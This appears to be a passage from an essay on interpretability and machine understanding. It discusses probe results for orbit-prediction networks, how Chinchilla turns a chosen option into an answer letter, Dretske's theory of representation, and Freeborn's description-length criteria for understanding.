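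To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers used a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method wasn't the problem.

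In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the fixed list of 7,000 intervals. The original network received each interval as an unrelated symbol and had learned only roughly which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates in a simpler setup with one planet, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received. The table shows how well probes could read two kinds of quantity from the activations, where 1 is perfect.

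| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have worked like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, while with two it worked more like Newton. The Keplerian network predicted better, so a judge who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the network that had less of the deeper law. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Othello-GPT's internal board because it comes from probes rather than edits.

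Freeborn ranks Kepler's understanding of orbits above that of Tycho Brahe, who recorded where the planets had been, and below that of Newton, who could explain why their orbits are ellipses. On that view, the Keplerian network has some understanding of orbits, but less than a Newtonian one would have.

### From an answer to a letter

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question has to select an option and produce its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, does this. Chinchilla uses attention heads, components that move information from one place in a text to another. One group, the content gatherers, carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Another group, the correct letter heads, uses that information to find the matching letter and raise its score.

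Later studies of other models broadly agree. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that a few heads in the later layers raise the score of the chosen symbol, and do so in much the same way across tasks. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes answering as two stages, in which the model selects an option and then connects it with a symbol. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that draw mainly on the text of the options, not their letters, and pass on which option the model has selected.

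A model could therefore select the right option and still give the wrong letter, and training on letters might improve only the second stage.

These findings explain how a model turns its chosen option into a letter better than they explain why it chose that option. The same heads could pass on a choice based on chemistry or on a preference for the longest answer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to do for chemistry what Li and colleagues did for Othello. They could look for activations that represent, for example, whether a reaction gives off heat, change them, and see whether the model picks a different option.

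### How training can give a state its meaning

It is natural to say that some of Othello-GPT's activations stand for discs, but it's less clear what makes this true. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that suits selection training well. He starts from natural signs. Smoke indicates fire, but smoke can't be mistaken about fire in the way that a belief can. On his account, a state inside an animal can come to represent something, and to be wrong about it, as follows:

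1. The state occurs when a certain condition holds, so it indicates that condition.
2. A certain action earns a reward when the condition holds.
3. The rewards turn the state into a cause of the action, and they do so because the state indicates the condition.
4. The state now has the job of indicating the condition. If it occurs when the condition doesn't hold, the animal has misrepresented its situation.

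A pigeon might have a brain state that occurs when it sees malignant tissue. Rewarding the pigeon with grain links this state to pecking the left key, and the state comes to mean something like "malignant". If Dretske is right, feedback on choices is enough to create meaning, without any explanation.

He contrasts this with a thermostat, which contains a strip of metal that bends with the temperature. The strip controls the furnace because engineers connected it that way, so they gave it its job. The same goes for Havlík's picture program, which followed a procedure somebody had written. A trained network is more like the pigeon, because its training made the connections. Unlike in Dretske's simplest cases, the training also created most of the states it connected.

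In Dretske's terms, probes can show that a state indicates something, and edits can show that the state affects the choice. Researchers also need to know how the training went to show that the state came to affect the choice because of what it indicates. There is good evidence of the first two for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues came closest to showing all three, because they followed the addition method as it formed.

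A state needs much more than content to be a concept in Brandom's sense. On Dretske's account, the pigeon's state could mean "malignant" even if the bird had no idea what follows from malignancy.

### Which of two features a state means

Suppose that every malignant slide in the pigeon's training was also dark. A state that indicated malignancy would then also indicate darkness. If the bird later pecks the left key for a dark benign slide, it might be wrong about the tissue or right about the darkness. Dretske has to say which, because whether the state misrepresents the slide depends on what the state represents.

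The training history supports both answers. The experimenters rewarded the bird for picking malignant slides, so pecking at dark slides earned grain only because those slides were malignant. But the bird's state responded to darkness, and the grain would have reinforced that state in the same way if the experimenters had wanted it to pick dark slides.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example of the same difficulty in physics. An object circles a centre at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. Its motion fits both an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance and one that grows in proportion to the distance, because both have a strength of 1 at that radius. Even a perfect and endless recording of the orbit can't distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 reveals which attraction is present, because the first then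 has a strength of 1/4 and the second a strength of 2.

Suppose a network trained only on the circular orbit has a state that tracks the attraction. Testing the network on the released object would show how it extends what it learned. But on Dretske's view, the state's meaning comes from the network's training, which did not favour one law over the other.

Dretske considered a related problem in his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* and suggested that some creatures can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. If the pigeon's state occurred in response to darkness on some slides, crowded cells on others and invading cells on still others, the obvious thing these had in common would be malignancy. A critic could say that the state means "dark or crowded or invading". Dretske replied that a creature that keeps learning new cues has no fixed list for the state to mean. This is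 a reasonable answer for a flexible learner, but it doesn't help with a bird that relies on one cue or a classifier that has stopped learning.

When two features always occurred together in training, it seems best to accept that the state doesn't mean one rather than the other. Adding pale malignant slides and dark benign ones to the training would separate these two features, though others might still occur together. The addition network has a more extreme version of this problem. Nothing in its training connected its symbols with quantities, so they could just as well stand for 113 chairs in a ring, with the task being to move a certain number of places around it.

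### Memorising as the limiting case

Freeborn's account of understanding largely sidesteps these questions about meaning. It assumes that states inside a machine can be about things in some way or other, and sets four conditions for a system to understand a property of something:

- the system contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
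- stable links connect the parts of the model with the parts of the thing, such as the convention that each symbol in a list of moves stands for a square;
- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and memorising is the point at which it runs out. A system that memorises has to store more for every example it meets, while one that has found a regularity does not. Freeborn expresses this with description lengths, measured in bits:

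L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to reproduce the data once the hypothesis is known. For addition modulo 113, a full list of answers takes 12,769 × log₂ 113 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The rule fits on one line and determines every answer, so L(D | H) is zero.

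This is hard to apply to an actual network. The addition network has over 200,000 weights, which take up far more space than the list of answers. The description of its method is short, however, so Freeborn refers to a system's "effective" description length. But researchers have to find that description, and the multiplication networks show how easily they can overlook it.

Being short isn't enough either, since shortcuts such as "malignant slides are dark" are also short. Freeborn adds that a system's answers should stay roughly the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the lighting in a photograph. The tester has to decide what is irrelevant, so looking inside a system doesn't remove the need for well-designed tests from outside.

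Freeborn concludes that the addition network acquired this kind of understanding when it stopped memorising, and that Othello-GPT understands the game and the state of the board. But he expects most trained networks to have what he calls fractured understanding, a patchwork of real regularities that each hold only in some situations. One of his examples is that large language models can rely on many partial rules for arithmetic and fail more often as the numbers get larger. According to Freeborn, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly observes that one model may handle different tasks by different mechanisms, only some of which resemble understanding.

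The conditions are deliberately easy to meet. A pocket calculator seems to meet them for addition, since its circuits work out sums without a list of answers and its keys have fixed meanings. Many people would reject the account for that reason. Freeborn answers that he is proposing one useful sense of "understanding" and not trying to capture everything people mean by it.

In terms of the four levels, a system that meets these conditions is following its task and may have a limited grasp of the subject matter, but it need not know what it is doing. Othello-GPT's activations represent the board, but none of these experiments tested whether they also represent the fact that it is predicting moves in a game.
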